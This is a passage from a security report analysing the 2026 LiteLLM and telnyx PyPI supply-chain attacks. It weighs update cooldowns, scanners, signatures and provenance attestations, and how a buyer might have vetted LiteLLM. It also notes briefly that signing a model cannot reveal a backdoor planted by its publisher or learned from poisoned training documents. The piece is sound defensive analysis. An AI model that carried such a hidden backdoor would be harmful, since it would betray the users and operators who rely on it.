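PyPI gives a cooldown of three days, or 4,320 minutes, as an example. The two exposure times PyPI reported for March were 2 hours 32 minutes (152 minutes) for LiteLLM and 3 hours 42 minutes (222 minutes) for telnyx, so the wait was longer by factors of

4,320 ÷ 152 ≈ 28 and 4,320 ÷ 222 ≈ 19.

A user with this rule would have received neither. It does less well against some of the other attacks described earlier.

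| Harmful release | Time available | Would a three-day wait have kept it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 h 44 min | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Yes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | About 12 hours | Yes |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | Only for the first three days |
| xz Utils 5.6.0 | 34 days | No |

A one-day wait would have worked just as well for the four quickest cases. But the table includes only attacks that somebody detected, so it makes cooldowns look more effective than they are. Attackers can also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for its first week.

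### What the wait costs

Six days before the October attack, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported advice to install a LiteLLM patch immediately. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the new patch just as attackers were learning what it fixed. If Jensen and colleagues are right that attacks now follow releases, waiting three days is more dangerous than it was a couple of years ago.

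A rough calculation helps to compare the two risks. Suppose a firm builds its gateway once a day, at a random time, and always takes the newest LiteLLM. A day has 1,440 minutes, so its chance of catching at least one of the two hijacked releases in 2026 was

1 − (1 − 152/1,440) × (1 − 104/1,440) ≈ 17%.

If LiteLLM had published six severe fixes that year, an illustrative number, the cooldown would have left the firm exposed to known flaws for 18 extra days. Assuming the two kinds of break-in do equal damage, the cooldown was worth having if the chance of an attack through one of those flaws during those 18 days was below 17%. That seems likely for a gateway that only the firm's staff can reach, but is much less clear for one open to the internet.

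Unlike most packages, LiteLLM has been hijacked. Delaying updates to a typical dependency has far less benefit, but it also carries far less risk, because few of the dependency's flaws will need urgent fixes.

Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, avoid most of the harm from delaying updates by exempting security fixes from the waiting period by default. The exemption applies only if someone has published an advisory identifying the release as a fix. If maintainers release a fix quietly and announce the flaw later, the tools will treat the fix as an ordinary update and wait, while an attacker with an AI model may recognise it at once.

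### If everybody waited

One objection to waiting is that somebody has to install a release before anyone notices that it is harmful. The March attack was discovered because McMahon's machine crashed. If every user had waited three days, all of them, including McMahon, would have installed the malware on the fourth day.

Scanners can examine a package without being infected by it. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the company's automated tools blocked both harmful versions within seconds of publication. Sonatype sells those tools, and PyPI received no report for another 79 minutes, so early detection by one company may protect only its customers. In October, a security researcher gave the first warning after less than half an hour.

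Even without scanners, most users could wait before the objection had much force. Suppose the time to the first report depends only on how many people install a release straight away. If nine in ten of them started waiting, the expected time would rise from 79 minutes to 790, or about 13 hours. PyPI then took another 73 minutes to quarantine the package. The total would reach three days only when the number of early installers had fallen by a factor of

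(4,320 − 73) ÷ 79 ≈ 54.

A three-day cooldown would keep working on average until roughly 98% of early installers started waiting. This estimate rests on a single attack, in which badly written malware crashed machines. Without those crashes, the first report could have taken much longer, and far fewer people could have waited safely. Cooldowns work best when firms also pay for scanning, or at least run new releases on isolated machines.

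### What signatures and attestations prove

Pinning and cooldowns control when a release arrives. Signatures and attestations help a user establish where it came from. A provenance attestation for a package typically works like this:

1. The release pipeline proves its identity to a certificate service, which gives it a certificate that expires within minutes.
2. The pipeline signs a statement containing the package's checksum and the names of the repository and workflow that built it.
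3. A public log records the signature, so nobody can quietly add or replace one later.
4. The user's software recomputes the checksum, verifies the signature, and compares the repository and workflow with the ones the user expects.

The fourth step, checking that the signature belongs to a signer the user has specified, is the easiest to neglect. Anyone can set up a pipeline and produce a valid attestation with it, so a valid signature means little without this check.

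A missing signature or attestation can reveal an upload made with a stolen token, as in March, but it can also be an innocent mistake. LiteLLM once published an unsigned version of its container image because the build had needed a patch, and users who verified signatures could not upgrade to it. If this happens often, people will turn the check off.

The same approach can work for models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) argues that models face much the same difficulty as packages and proposes signing them and attesting to their origin. The publisher computes a checksum for every file in the model's repository, including settings and any Python code, lists the checksums in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, recomputes every checksum, and rejects the model if a file has changed.

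After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July, a firm could use the publisher's signature to check even a model it had never downloaded, provided the publisher kept its signing credentials where the intruder couldn't reach them.

A signature on a model can't reveal a backdoor. A publisher who planted one would sign the model, and so would an honest publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents. An attestation can list the base model and datasets used to build a model, but outsiders can't confirm the list by repeating the training.

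### Vetting LiteLLM on 20 October 2026

A careful buyer who assessed LiteLLM the day before the second attack would have found plenty of evidence, most of it good.

| Subject | What the buyer could have known | Likely verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance | Frequent releases, with fixes for several older versions | Pass |
| Reporting flaws | A security team and a programme that paid for reports | Pass |
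| Known flaws | Several serious ones during 2026, with fixes available | Pass, if up to date |
| Release process | Trusted publishing, signed images, separate repositories for testing and release | Pass |
| Outside review | A forensic review in March and a continuing audit by Veria Labs | Pass |
| Current version | 1.106.2, later confirmed clean | Pass |
| Reliability | Eleven published reports of faults since January | Concern |

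In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia also told users that the company had added Scorecard to its repositories, along with Allstar, a tool that enforces security settings on GitHub. LiteLLM announced that independent auditors would verify its recertification under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards for how companies manage security. A buyer who wanted a certificate would probably have accepted this, even though the recertification was not yet complete.

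LiteLLM's own fault reports may have been the best public clue. In September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory. LiteLLM explained that it had merged a fix on 3 September but, two days later, declared version 1.100.0 stable without including it. This suggests the team was releasing versions faster than it could check them. However, most software companies have bad weeks and few report them so frankly, so a buyer who marked LiteLLM down for these reports would have favoured rivals that disclosed nothing.

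The buyer couldn't have known the facts that mattered, including that LiteLLM had relaxed the approval rule that week and that an experimental system held a token with the owner's full rights. A diligent outsider might have found the leaked master key, which had appeared in a public repository in May, but couldn't have learned that it still worked without breaking in.

Some controls on the buyer's side would have helped regardless of what LiteLLM did. Pinning version 1.106.2 would have kept the malware out. For anyone who installed with pip, so would a three-day cooldown, which blocks releases less than three days old. pip's cooldown doesn't cover container images. Firms that used those had to pin an image by its digest, the checksum of the whole image, because the attacker's version had taken over the labels `latest` and `main-stable`.

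A firm that installed the malware could still have limited the damage by letting its gateway connect only to the model providers it used. The malware sent what it stole to www.litellm.dev. Park (2026) reports in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that this domain was registered only on 13 October. The restriction would have blocked the connection even if nobody had recognised the domain as suspicious.

Short-lived credentials would have helped less than usual. According to Singh, the backdoor reran the credential stealer every hour, so it could have collected new credentials as the old ones expired. Spending limits on each model provider's key would have helped more, since the attacker was soon testing which models the stolen accounts could use.

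Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed the malicious version. Dholakia had said LiteLLM planned to add provenance attestations, but an attestation would have correctly named the genuine release workflow, which had fetched its source code from the attacker's repository. An attestation that recorded only where the workflow ran would not have revealed that repository. Even if it had also recorded the source, it would have helped only users who noticed the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI".

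Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed its images with short-lived certificates instead of a stored key, which is safer because there is no longer a signing key to steal. The new verification command, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), checks that the signature came from the company's release workflow, but the October image would presumably have passed this check too.

Comparing the package with the public source would have worked better, but it can raise false alarms. Singh found that the source archive on PyPI didn't match the code under its version tag. It was closest to a later state of the code, with five files edited. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases, so a tool that flagged any difference would also have flagged version 1.106.2. The fifth edit added one line, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool include the folder that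 held the malware.
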